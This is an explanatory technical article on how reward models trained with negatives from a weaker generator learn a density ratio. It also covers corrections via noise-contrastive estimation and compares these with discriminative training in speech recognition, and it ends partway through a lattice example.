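# Training reward models with contrastive negatives from a weaker generator

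## What are the losing outputs in reward-model training supposed to represent?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, which should be higher for better outputs. Developers use reward models to improve language models that have already learned to imitate text. The language model being improved is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. A generator is any model that writes outputs for the reward model's training data. It can be the policy itself, an older copy of the policy, or a smaller model.

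Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, illustrate the training data with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer, y⁺, recommends a polite acknowledgement with an explanation and a new deadline. The other, y⁻, recommends telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. This curt answer is the negative, the output whose score training should lower.

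The training pair contains one of many possible bad replies to that email. If it is there because someone compared the two answers and preferred the polite one, it represents only itself. But if it was included because training needed something to contrast with the polite answer, it represents everything else the policy could have written. Developers use the same loss function in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss.

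### The pairwise loss

A reward model is usually made from a pretrained language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) with a linear layer that turns the final hidden state into one number, r(x,y). Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one option beats another:

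P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive it from a picture of noisy choice. Each answer has a fixed reward plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes whichever total is larger. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the formula follows exactly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice in the data:

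L = −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

Write Δ for the gap r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻), and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. One step of training moves the parameters along

(1 − σ(Δ)) · ( ∇r(x,y⁺) − ∇r(x,y⁻) )

The step raises the polite answer's score and lowers the curt answer's score with equal weight. That weight is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.88 when the polite answer trails by 2, 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the polite answer leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes this as implicit hard-example mining, but it isn't quite right to put the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores, since pairs in the wrong order get larger ones.

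The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the professor's email doesn't change it. Training also moves the scores of other answers, because the same parameters score every answer, but no term in the loss controls where those scores go.

### Scoring against every output

Compare a model that turns scores into probabilities over all outputs at once:

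p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(s(x,y′)), summed over every possible output y′

Z(x) is the partition function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses the same model with an energy E = −s in place of the score s, so good outputs have low energy.

Suppose the data contain only the prompt and the polite answer. Maximum likelihood raises the logarithm of that answer's probability, which is s(x,y⁺) − log Z(x). The first part has gradient ∇s(x,y⁺). For the second part, the chain rule gives

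∇ log Z(x) = (1/Z(x)) · Σ exp(s(x,y)) ∇s(x,y) = Σ p(y|x) ∇s(x,y)

because exp(s(x,y)) / Z(x) is just p(y|x) again. Putting the two together:

∇ log p(y⁺|x) = ∇s(x,y⁺) − Σ p(y|x) ∇s(x,y)

The first term raises the score of the observed output. The second term lowers the score of every output, including the observed one, in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns it. The net upward weight on the observed output is therefore 1 − p(y⁺|x).

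Suppose there are three possible answers: a polite one that scores 2, a curt one that scores 1 and an off-topic one that scores 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The polite answer then gets a net push of +0.33, the curt one −0.24 and the off-topic one −0.09. If the off-topic answer scored 4 instead, it would hold most of the probability and get most of the downward push. The second term is valuable because it acts most strongly on whichever wrong outputs the model currently overrates.

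Without the off-topic answer, only two outputs exist, so Z(x) has two terms and p(y⁺|x) becomes σ( s(x,y⁺) − s(x,y⁻) ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Zeng and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as modeling a preference for one output over all outputs, and learning from comparisons as modeling a preference within a pair. They say the two coincide when the pair contains every possible output.

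The pairwise loss leaves nothing out when a person has actually compared two answers, because those were the only options and Z(x) cancels in the ratio of p(y⁺|x) to p(y⁺|x) + p(y⁻|x). But the person who wrote the polite email as a demonstration could have written anything, so the downward push should apply to every alternative. If a trainer adds one curt email and applies the pairwise loss, that email takes the place of all the alternatives.

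### Why the full sum is out of reach

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 8 × 10^469, possible outputs of exactly 100 tokens. A machine that had scored 10^18 outputs every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^35 of them. Summing over all possible outputs is also infeasible for shorter texts. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) scored continuations of only 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, and the sum over all possible continuations had about 10^188 terms. Computing the partition function once would not be enough either, because it changes at every parameter update, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out.

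The policy avoids the problem by normalising one token at a time. A 100-token answer then takes 100 sums over 50,000 options, or five million terms in all. A reward model gives one score to the finished text, and that score doesn't split into per-token pieces. Some older models have scores that do split, such as the linear-chain conditional random field, a classical model for labelling sequences in which each label interacts only with its neighbours. Dai and Du show how dynamic programming uses this structure to sum over all K^T label sequences exactly, for K labels and T positions, in a number of steps proportional to T·K². Speech recognisers use related structure through lattices, which are compact graphs of likely transcriptions.

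The second term can still be estimated for text because it is an average over p(y|x). Drawing a few outputs from p(y|x) and averaging their gradients gives an estimate that is correct in expectation, without computing Z(x). But drawing from p(y|x) is also hard. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the gradient-based samplers common for images do not apply to discrete text, and that Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time, scales badly to large vocabularies and large transformers.

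Trainers therefore draw from another distribution, q, that is easier to sample. Dai and Du classify most of the standard training methods for such models by their choice of q. The gradient differs from the maximum-likelihood gradient wherever q differs from p. They give the example of a model that wrongly assigns high scores to a region far from any data. Exact maximum likelihood draws negatives from that region and corrects the error. Methods whose samples start at the data and move only a short distance never reach the region, so they don't correct the error.

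Each negative in a reward-model pair is sampled from a distribution q, and it is often the only negative for its prompt. Some methods correct for the choice of q by dividing each exponentiated score by that output's probability under q. The ordinary pairwise loss has no such correction. When q is a weaker generator, the learned score tends towards a density ratio, which is the output's probability under the better source divided by its probability under the weaker one.

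### Where negatives come from

The obvious choice for q is the current policy, since the reward model will have to score its outputs. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which deals with rewards for individual reasoning steps, takes this approach, sampling four wrong answers per question from the model itself. When a problem is so easy that the model keeps answering correctly, the method creates wrong answers through edits, such as swapping an arithmetic operator or inverting a sign.

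An earlier checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from before its latest training. In SPIN, a self-play method from Zeng and colleagues, the previous round's model answers every prompt in a set of human demonstrations, and a pairwise loss then ranks the demonstration above that answer. SPIN computes the score from the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model, but its pairs have the same form as those used to train one. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) applies a similar scheme to diffusion models, which are used mostly for images. The positives are always target samples, and the previous round's model supplies the negatives. Its reward model kept improving from round to round, but by smaller amounts.

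A smaller or separately trained model can also supply the losing outputs. Bakhtin and colleagues trained classifiers to give high scores to human text and low scores to text from language models with 45 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They aimed to detect and improve generated text. The classifiers weren't called reward models, but they are built in much the same way, since each learns to give a whole text a single score that depends on its source.

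Edited negatives are good outputs with a fault introduced. In the running example, a program could delete the apology from the polite email. These negatives are very close to the positive and contain a known fault, but they cover only the faults someone thought to program. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) added captions with a single error to the candidates for an image, and every scorer it tested ranked the original caption above its edited copy at least 93% of the time. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, list a variant from dialogue research that keeps a good reply but changes the preceding context so that the reply becomes a bad one.

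### Who decides the winner

How a pair is labelled is separate from where its outputs come from. In a judged pair, a person or a model has compared the two outputs. In a source-labelled pair, the winner is chosen by which generator wrote each output, without anyone reading them.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, in which the losing output is the one a labeller judged worse. The fine-tuned policy writes both outputs for the same prompt, so a reward model cannot pick the winner by recognising which generator wrote it. However, the labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. They also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, and for about a quarter of the training pairs the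 models on average scored the rejected answer higher. Some of those labels are probably wrong. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the ten models most strongly favoured the rejected answer, and on 96% of the 500 where they most strongly favoured the chosen one.

Source-labelled pairs don't have this kind of disagreement, because they have no labellers. SPIN uses such pairs, as do inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward from demonstrations by always treating the demonstration as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Zeng and colleagues call this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality, but the model's answer must also be worse. If a small model writes a perfectly good email to the professor, a labeller may choose it, while a source label pushes its score down regardless. *Unsupervised Multimodal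 Reward Modeling* reports such a failure. After training with the policy's own captions as negatives, a scoring head had learned to tell human authors from models, and on a benchmark where models wrote both responses, this tendency conflicted with the correct labels.

Some pairs fall between the two types. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) samples several answers to each mathematics problem and pairs correct ones with incorrect ones. These pairs are closer to the judged kind because their labels depend on what the answers contain, even though nobody compares the answers directly. Edited pairs are closer to the source-labelled kind, with the editing program as the weaker source.

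### Why trainers use weaker generators

One reason to use negatives from a weaker generator is that they take less compute to produce. Bakhtin and colleagues relate a generator's compute to the number of parameters outside its input embedding layer. Their smallest transformer has 19 million of these and their largest has 1.36 billion, so by that measure a negative from the smallest takes about a seventieth as much compute.

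Another reason to use a weaker generator's outputs as negatives is that they often exist already. Evaluations and previous training rounds leave outputs from earlier checkpoints, and a developer who has paid for demonstrations can reuse each of them as a positive. Pairs judged by people become less useful as the policy changes, because its outputs move away from the ones people compared. Wang and colleagues note that repeated rounds of reinforcement learning may then require fresh annotation. Labeling outputs by their source requires no annotation in any round, and the weaker the generator, the more often the label is correct.

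The same weakness makes the pairs less informative. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easy negatives are to find and how good they are. Random token sequences are easy to produce, but one would have to draw a great many before getting anything close to real text. Dai and Du warn more generally that if noise samples are easy to tell from the data, the classifier succeeds without learning much about the data. This can happen quickly with the pairwise loss. Suppose a small model writes every email to the professor in broken English. The reward model can widen the gap to 5 on grammar alone. Each pair then contributes less than 1% of its maximum gradient, and no pair has yet required the reward model to separate a polite email from a curt one.

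## What does a reward model learn when its negatives come from a weaker generator?

Suppose a developer collects replies to the professor's email without limit. Skilled writers supply the winners, a small language model supplies the losers, and nobody compares the two. Let p(y|x) now stand for the probability that the writers produce reply y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the probability that the small model does. A reward model trained on these source-labelled pairs converges to

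r(x,y) = log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The score is the logarithm of a density ratio. It is high for replies that the writers produce more often than the small model does, whether or not those replies are good.

### Deriving the density ratio

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Each pair consists of a winner a from p and an independent loser b from q, so it turns up with probability p(a)q(b). The expected loss is

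L = −Σ p(a) q(b) log σ( r(a) − r(b) ), summed over all a and b

Now pick two particular outputs, a and b, and write Δ for r(a) − r(b). They can meet in two ways. Output a wins with probability p(a)q(b), when the writers produce a and the small model produces b. Output b wins with probability p(b)q(a). Together the two cases contribute

−p(a)q(b) log σ(Δ) − p(b)q(a) log σ(−Δ)

The derivative with respect to Δ is −p(a)q(b)(1 − σ(Δ)) + p(b)q(a)σ(Δ), and it reaches zero when

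σ(Δ) = p(a)q(b) / ( p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a) )

The best prediction is therefore the share of their meetings that a wins. Because σ(Δ) / (1 − σ(Δ)) = e^Δ, this becomes

Δ = log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) )

Setting r(y) = log( p(y)/q(y) ) gives every pair of outputs its best score gap, so no other scores can achieve a lower loss. In general, no single set of scores can match every pair's best gap, but this one does because the best gap between a and b is log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) ), where each term depends on only one output. The only other scores that do equally well are these with the same constant added to every output's score.

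Pan, Cai and colleagues prove a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO) in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). DPO applies the pairwise loss to the policy itself and uses a multiple of log(policy/reference policy) as the score. Their proof also assumes independent winners and losers, but it doesn't require human preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives a log density ratio from an information-theoretic objective instead.

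The idea comes from an older statistical technique. As Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) explain in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, a classifier that sees one item at a time and predicts whether it came from p or q converges to log p − log q, with no free constant when there are equally many samples from each. Training it requires samples from both distributions but not their probabilities, so a trainer can estimate a density ratio without intending to.

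The derivation requires q to cover the outputs. If the writers produce a reply that the small model never writes, that reply always wins, and the loss pushes its score toward infinity. The loss pushes the score of a reply that only the small model writes toward minus infinity. If neither source writes a reply, it appears in no pair and the loss leaves its score undetermined. Language models usually give every token sequence some probability, so coverage may hold in theory, but nobody will ever sample a reply with probability 10^−40. With top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, coverage fails even in theory.

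The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent log(p/q) for every output, and the data must be unlimited. A finite sample provides little information about outputs that rarely appear in it.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three replies to the professor. The good one apologises and proposes a sensible deadline. The subtly wrong one is just as polite but proposes a date after grades are due. The grossly wrong one is the curt reply. The table gives the probability of each reply under the writers, under a weak generator and under a strong policy, followed by the rewards from the formula with c(x) = 0.

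| Reply | Writers | Weak generator | Strong policy | Reward, weak negatives | Reward, on-policy negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.41 | −1.16 |
| Grossly wrong | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −2.64 | 0.92 |

With weak negatives, the subtly wrong reply earns a positive reward because the writers make this mistake 1.5 times as often as the weak generator, which mostly fails in cruder ways. The strong policy makes it 3.2 times as often as the writers, so on-policy negatives give the subtly wrong reply the lowest reward of the three. Since c(x) is arbitrary, only the gaps between rewards are meaningful. The good reply's reward is higher than the subtly wrong one's by 0.98 with weak negatives and 1.63 with on-policy negatives.

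Neither reward column measures quality. The reward model trained with on-policy negatives also gives the grossly wrong reply the highest reward. Human writers produce that reply 5% of the time and the strong policy 2% of the time, so it counts as evidence of a human author.

### Why judged pairs behave differently

Now suppose that a person reads both replies and chooses one, and that these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward r*. Let w(a,b) be how often the developer collects a comparison of a and b, and Δ* the true gap r*(a) − r*(b). The two outputs contribute

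−w(a,b) · [ σ(Δ*) log σ(Δ) + (1 − σ(Δ*)) log σ(−Δ) ]

The minimum lies at Δ = Δ* for any positive w(a,b), because w multiplies the whole expression. The generator affects only w, so the ideal reward model still learns r* when the weak generator writes one or both of the replies, provided the comparisons connect all the outputs. The generator determines only where the reward model has enough data to fit the score well.

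This relies on the reward model being able to represent r*. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO finds the reward function, among those the model can represent, whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by the number of times it was compared. These weights can determine the ranking if the model can't represent r*, but don't matter otherwise. The result is about DPO's implicit reward, but the same algebra applies to a separate reward model because it has the same loss.

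They give an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter. Raising the first output's score lowers the second's by the same amount, and the third's stays at zero. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third outputs, the fitted scores are close to 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best output last. With the same judges' preferences but equal numbers of all three comparisons, solving the same problem gives about −0.43, 0.43 and 0, which puts the best output first.

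A perfectly flexible reward model can still misrank outputs if no set of scores, one per output, fits all the preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example with outputs A, B and C. The log-odds of being preferred are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive. If each output had one score, the log-odds for A over C would have to be 6ε. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives A a score of 8ε/3, B a score of 10ε/3 and C a score of zero, so B ranks above A even though A usually beats B. Repeating the calculation with unequal weights shows that A moves ahead only when A–B comparisons are more than twice as common as each of the others.

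Such preferences can arise simply because people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when annotators have different rewards, DPO's result depends on which outputs the developer sampled, even with complete coverage and infinite data. In one example, two outputs appear equally often, and raising a third output's share of the data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) makes the same argument for Bradley-Terry rewards in general.

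*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) claims that a reward model depends on its training distribution while a preference model essentially doesn't. A preference model takes two outputs and predicts which will be preferred, so it doesn't have to give each output a single score that fits every comparison. The claim about reward models is right when no such score fits the preferences, but it is too strong when one does and the reward model can represent it. The paper also notes that with finite data or an approximate model, the preference model may depend on the distribution too.

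The choice of generator can also bias a reward model trained on judged pairs, but that bias comes from a poor fit and disappears if a single true reward exists and the model can represent it. With source-labelled pairs, the reward model estimates log(p/q), so its score still depends on q even when a larger model and more data make the estimate more accurate.

### Correcting for the source of the negatives

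If the generator's probabilities are available, a trainer can remove q from the answer. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, study how to fit p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y)) / Z(x) without computing the partition function. For each observed output y₀ they draw K negatives, y₁ to y_K, from a distribution q, and they define a corrected score

s̄(x,y) = s(x,y) − log q(y)

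The corrected score then goes into one of two objectives. The ranking objective asks which of the K + 1 outputs is the observed one, and training maximises the average of

log [ exp(s̄(x,y₀)) / Σ exp(s̄(x,yₖ)) ], summed over k = 0, …, K

With one negative, the objective is log σ( s̄(x,y₀) − s̄(x,y₁) ), which is the pairwise formula with s̄ in place of r. An ordinary reward model therefore learns s̄. To get s, which describes only the winners, the trainer has to add log q back to s̄.

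The binary objective looks at each output separately and estimates the probability that it is the observed one:

g(x,y) = exp(s̄(x,y) − γ) / ( exp(s̄(x,y) − γ) + K )

Training maximises log g for the observed output plus log(1 − g) for each negative. The constant γ replaces log Z(x), but it is the same for all inputs.

This difference affects consistency, which means that the estimate converges to the true distribution as the number of training examples grows. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking objective is consistent for any K of one or more. They assume finite sets of inputs and outputs, a q that gives every output positive probability, and some parameter setting that reproduces p(y|x) exactly. They also assume that the score varies continuously with the parameters and that the correct parameters lie inside a bounded region. The ranking objective allows Z(x) to vary between inputs, because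 all the candidates share an input and Z(x) cancels. The binary objective also needs a correct parameter setting at which Z(x) is the same for every input.

They give an example with two inputs and two outputs in which the binary objective converges to the wrong probabilities without that extra assumption. The partition function is 4 for one input and 6 for the other. For the first input, the true odds between the outputs are 1 to 3, but the binary objective converges to 3 to 7. It therefore estimates a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25, and neither more data nor more negatives will fix the error.

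The ranking objective therefore needs only one negative per example to converge to the right answer. As the number of negatives K grows, the estimates from both objectives become more precise and approach the precision of maximum likelihood. Ma and Collins contrast this with importance sampling, which reweights sampled negatives to approximate the gradient of the full sum. Its bias vanishes only as K goes to infinity.

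Ma and Collins also trained next-word predictors on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and measured perplexity, roughly the effective number of equally likely next tokens at each step. With their smallest network, the ranking objective's perplexity fell from 113.8 with 200 negatives to 110.6 with 1,600, while exact maximum likelihood gave 111.5. The binary objective did better, at 104.8, despite its weaker guarantee. Ma and Collins suggest this was because the network was flexible enough to keep Z(x) nearly constant. When they added a penalty that encouraged a constant Z(x), the ranking objective did better than the binary objective for the medium and large networks.

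Their q doesn't depend on the input, whereas a language model's distribution over replies depends on the prompt. But the ranking argument works separately for each prompt, so the correction can use log q(y|x). A developer who still has the weak generator can compute this by running it over the finished reply and summing the tokens' log-probabilities. In the worked example, adding log q to the weak-negative rewards gives −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, the logarithms of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Under ideal conditions, using a weak generator loses no information about the writers. The bias appears when the developer uses the uncorrected score in a way that doesn't cancel q out.

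### When the weak generator is also the reference policy

Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy. The objective is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the policy's average value of log(policy/reference), and β sets how expensive it is to move away. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the known solution:

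π(y|x) ∝ reference(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Here π is the best policy, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all outputs. The solution follows from rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to π, which is smallest when the two are equal. Substituting the density ratio for r gives

π(y|x) ∝ reference(y|x) · ( p(y|x)/q(y|x) )^(1/β)

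If the weak generator is the reference and β = 1, q cancels and π = p. In the worked example, the weights are 0.20 × 4 = 0.80, 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.70 × 0.071 ≈ 0.05. This removes the bias, but the policy has only learned to reproduce the writers' distribution, including their mistakes. Pan and colleagues note the same special case for DPO and conclude that the quality of the winners limits what training can achieve.

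Chen and colleagues suppose that one output comes from the best policy for a true reward r* and the others come from the reference policy. A model trained to pick out the best policy's output then recovers r*/β plus a constant for each prompt. A model trained on source labels can therefore learn a real reward if the losers come from the reference policy and the winners' distribution is the reference distribution reweighted by that reward. There is no such guarantee when the winners come from skilled writers and the losers from a small language model.

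### Residual energy-based models

Bakhtin and colleagues built a text generator in 2020 that has this cancellation in its design. They froze an ordinary language model, the base, and combined it with one of their classifiers for human and machine text. With the classifier's negated score as the energy function E, the final model is

joint(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(−E(x,y)) / Z(x)

The base model supplies the negatives and is also part of the final model, which multiplies the base model's probability for a text by exp(−E). E was trained with the binary objective. At the optimum, −E equals log(p/base), where p is the data distribution, so the product is p. Reaching this optimum requires the base model to cover the same texts as the data and E to be flexible enough to represent the log ratio. Text was generated by sampling up to 10,000 continuations from the base model and then choosing one with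 probability proportional to exp(−E).

On a test set of news articles, a 12-layer base model with 203 million parameters had a perplexity of 17.57, and an ordinary language model with 408 million parameters reached 15.74. Adding a 125-million-parameter energy function to the smaller model lowered its perplexity to about 14.6, and this joint model still had fewer parameters than the larger one. In a comparison with 24-layer base models and equal parameter counts, the ordinary model reached 13.92 and the joint model about 12.4. The joint model's figures are estimates because computing them exactly would require the partition function.

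Part of this gain came because the energy function processed the finished text in both directions. When Bakhtin and colleagues restricted it to processing left to right, the 12-layer joint model's perplexity was about 15.6, barely better than the larger ordinary model's. In human evaluations on 333 news openings, the joint model with the 125-million-parameter energy function beat its base model about 56% of the time. A version that started from a larger network pretrained on outside data did so about 59% of the time.

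The energy function wasn't reliable by itself. It rated blocks of random tokens above real text, probably because its training data included no such blocks as positives or negatives. This did little harm in the joint model, where the base model gives random tokens a tiny probability. A reward model loses that protection when a developer uses it with a different policy.

The cancellation doesn't make a poor generator useful in practice, either. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that their method works only if the base model is already strong, because the energy function can only select from texts that the base model generates.

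### When the reference is a stronger policy

In reinforcement learning for language models, the reference is often the fine-tuned model from which training starts. If the negatives came from a weaker generator, q no longer cancels. With β = 1, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · reference(y|x) / q(y|x)

The policy ends up with the writers' distribution multiplied by an error factor. This factor is largest for outputs that the reference model produces often and the weak generator rarely produces, such as a strong model's characteristic mistakes.

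In the worked example, the factor is 2.5 for the good reply, 4.8 for the subtly wrong one and 0.03 for the grossly wrong one. After normalising, their probabilities are about 0.73, 0.26 and 0.0005. Training has almost eliminated the grossly wrong reply, but it has cut the subtly wrong one only from 0.48 to 0.26. On-policy negatives would have cut it to 0.15, the correct value.

Suppose instead that the weak generator makes the subtle mistake only 2% of the time and writes the grossly wrong reply 78% of the time, with the good reply still at 20%. The density ratio for the subtly wrong reply rises from 1.5 to 7.5, while the good reply's stays at 4. The reward model now scores the subtly wrong reply above the good one, and training raises the subtly wrong reply's probability from 0.48 to 0.64.

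Pan and colleagues argue that the losers' quality often matters less than the winners'. If two loser distributions differ only where the winners' probability is small, their density ratios can lead to similar policies. In their experiments, changing the quality of the losers while keeping the winners fixed made little difference to DPO's performance. Their argument fits the grossly wrong reply, whose reward is very low whether the weak generator writes it 70% or 78% of the time. It doesn't cover the subtly wrong reply, which the writers produce 15% of the time and for which a change of eight percentage points in the weak generator's output reversed the ranking.

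When both models' probabilities are available, the developer can convert the reward before using it:

corrected r = r + log q(y|x) − log reference(y|x)

Applying this conversion to the weak-negative rewards in the table gives 0.47, −1.16 and 0.92, which are exactly the on-policy rewards. The conversion can't correct errors in r, which are likely to be worst for replies that the weak generator rarely writes.

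Even the corrected reward reproduces the writers' distribution only at β = 1. A smaller β raises the density ratio to a higher power, so the policy concentrates on the reply with the largest ratio. In the next table, every run starts from the strong policy, and the reward stays fixed during training.

| Source of negatives | β | Good | Subtly wrong | Grossly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
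| Strong policy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weak generator | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Weak generator with few subtle errors | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | below 0.01 |
| Strong policy | 0.1 | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Weak generator | 0.1 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Weak generator with few subtle errors | 0.1 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, negatives from the original weak generator give the best policy in the table. The reward model trained on them happens to rank the good reply first, whereas the one trained on the strong policy's negatives ranks the grossly wrong reply first. But if the weak generator seldom makes the subtle mistake, training on its negatives at the same β produces a policy that makes that mistake almost every time.

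## How does speech recognition sum over competing transcriptions?

Speech researchers were training models against a sum over all possible outputs long before reward models existed. The possible transcriptions of a recording include every sequence of words. No recogniser can score them all, so researchers have tried several ways of shortening the sum and measured the drawbacks of each.

A traditional recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model estimates how probable the recording is given a transcription. The language model estimates how probable that transcription is as text, without using the recording. The recogniser multiplies the two probabilities and outputs the transcription with the highest product.

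Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct transcription, divided by the number of words in the correct transcription. If someone dictates "send a new date" and the recogniser writes "sent anew date", correcting the output takes three edits and the correct transcription has four words, so the error rate is 75%.

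Training usually starts with frame-level cross-entropy. The recogniser cuts the recording into frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and training raises the probability of the correct sound label in each frame separately. This objective does not account for which whole transcriptions the recogniser might confuse with the correct one.

### The MMI criterion

Maximum mutual information (MMI) training, which dates from 1986, does take account of them. It maximises

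log [ acoustic(x|y⁺) · language(y⁺) / Σ acoustic(x|y) · language(y) ], summed over every possible transcription y

where x is the recording and y⁺ the correct transcription. Write s(x,y) for log acoustic(x|y) + log language(y), and this becomes log [ exp(s(x,y⁺)) / Z(x) ]. So MMI is maximum likelihood for the model that scores against every output, with the partition function as its denominator.

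The gradient has the same two parts as well. Michel (2026), in *Language Model Integration Into Acoustic Model Training*, a doctoral dissertation at RWTH Aachen University, derives it for the log-probability that the acoustic network gives to sound label a in frame t:

α · [ P(a in frame t, given the correct transcription) − P(a in frame t, given only the recording) ]

Here α is the weight on the acoustic score. The first probability corresponds to the upward push, ∇s(x,y⁺), and can lie between zero and one because the correct words can line up with the frames in more than one way. The second corresponds to the downward push, Σ p(y|x) ∇s(x,y). Training usually changes only the acoustic model and keeps the language model fixed.

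Speech recognition is a clean test of these approximations because, unlike a typical prompt in reward modelling, a recording has essentially one correct transcription. Any other transcription is worse, apart from variant spellings. Most word sequences also sound nothing like the recording and add almost nothing to Z(x), whereas a request for an email has many more plausible outputs.

### N-best lists

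The simplest approximation sums over only the N highest-scoring transcriptions. Michel tested it on attention-based encoder-decoder models, neural networks that produce a transcription one token at a time, based on the recording and all previous tokens. At every training step, a beam search extended a fixed number of partial transcriptions in parallel and dropped the others. If the correct transcription was missing from the final list, it replaced the lowest-scoring entry.

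He trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of read audiobooks. On the harder of its two development sets, the word error rate was 6.5% with cross-entropy alone. It fell to 6.2% with a list of two transcriptions, 6.0% with four and 5.8% with six. Longer lists, up to sixteen, gave no further improvement.

A list of two contains the correct transcription and one competitor, so its objective is the pairwise formula. In these experiments, training with a single negative gained 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for a longer list. But that negative was the strongest competitor the search could find for the current model, so the result provides little evidence about negatives from a weaker model.

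Michel also tried to cover far more transcriptions by merging partial ones that shared their last k tokens. With k = 1 and eight partial transcriptions kept at each step, the sum covered about 12 trillion transcriptions on average. Their total probability rose from exp(−9.9) to exp(−7.1), a factor of about 16, though Michel describes it as three orders of magnitude. The word error rate was 6.2%, worse than the 5.8% from a plain list of eight.

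The merging itself was probably to blame. After a merge, several histories share one set of next-token probabilities, although the model would have given each history its own. When Michel restricted the model to five tokens of context, he could merge with almost no error. The sum then covered about 630 transcriptions, and the word error rate was 6.2%, compared with 6.4% for a list of eight. Covering more competitors helped slightly when their scores were right, but restricting the context had already raised the error rate by more than that.

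### Building and summing a lattice

Merging works better in older recognisers because their language models look back only a few words. If two partial transcriptions end at the same moment and share those last few words, any continuation gets the same score after either one, so the recogniser can store their continuations once, in a structure called a lattice.

To build a lattice from a training recording, the recogniser keeps every transcription whose probability is above a threshold, instead of only the best. Each arc in the lattice is a word with a start time, an end time and a matching sequence of sound labels. The trainer usually builds the lattices once and keeps their structure. Only the acoustic scores change during training, so the set of competing transcriptions gradually goes out of date.

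Here is a small lattice for "send a new date". The numbers 0 to 4 mark points in time, and each word's weight is its exponentiated score. For simplicity, the language model's score for a word doesn't depend on context.

| Word | From–to | Weight | Probability | Push on its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| send | 0–1 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| sent | 0–1 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| a | 1–2 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
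| new | 2–3 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| anew | 1–3 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| date | 3–4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

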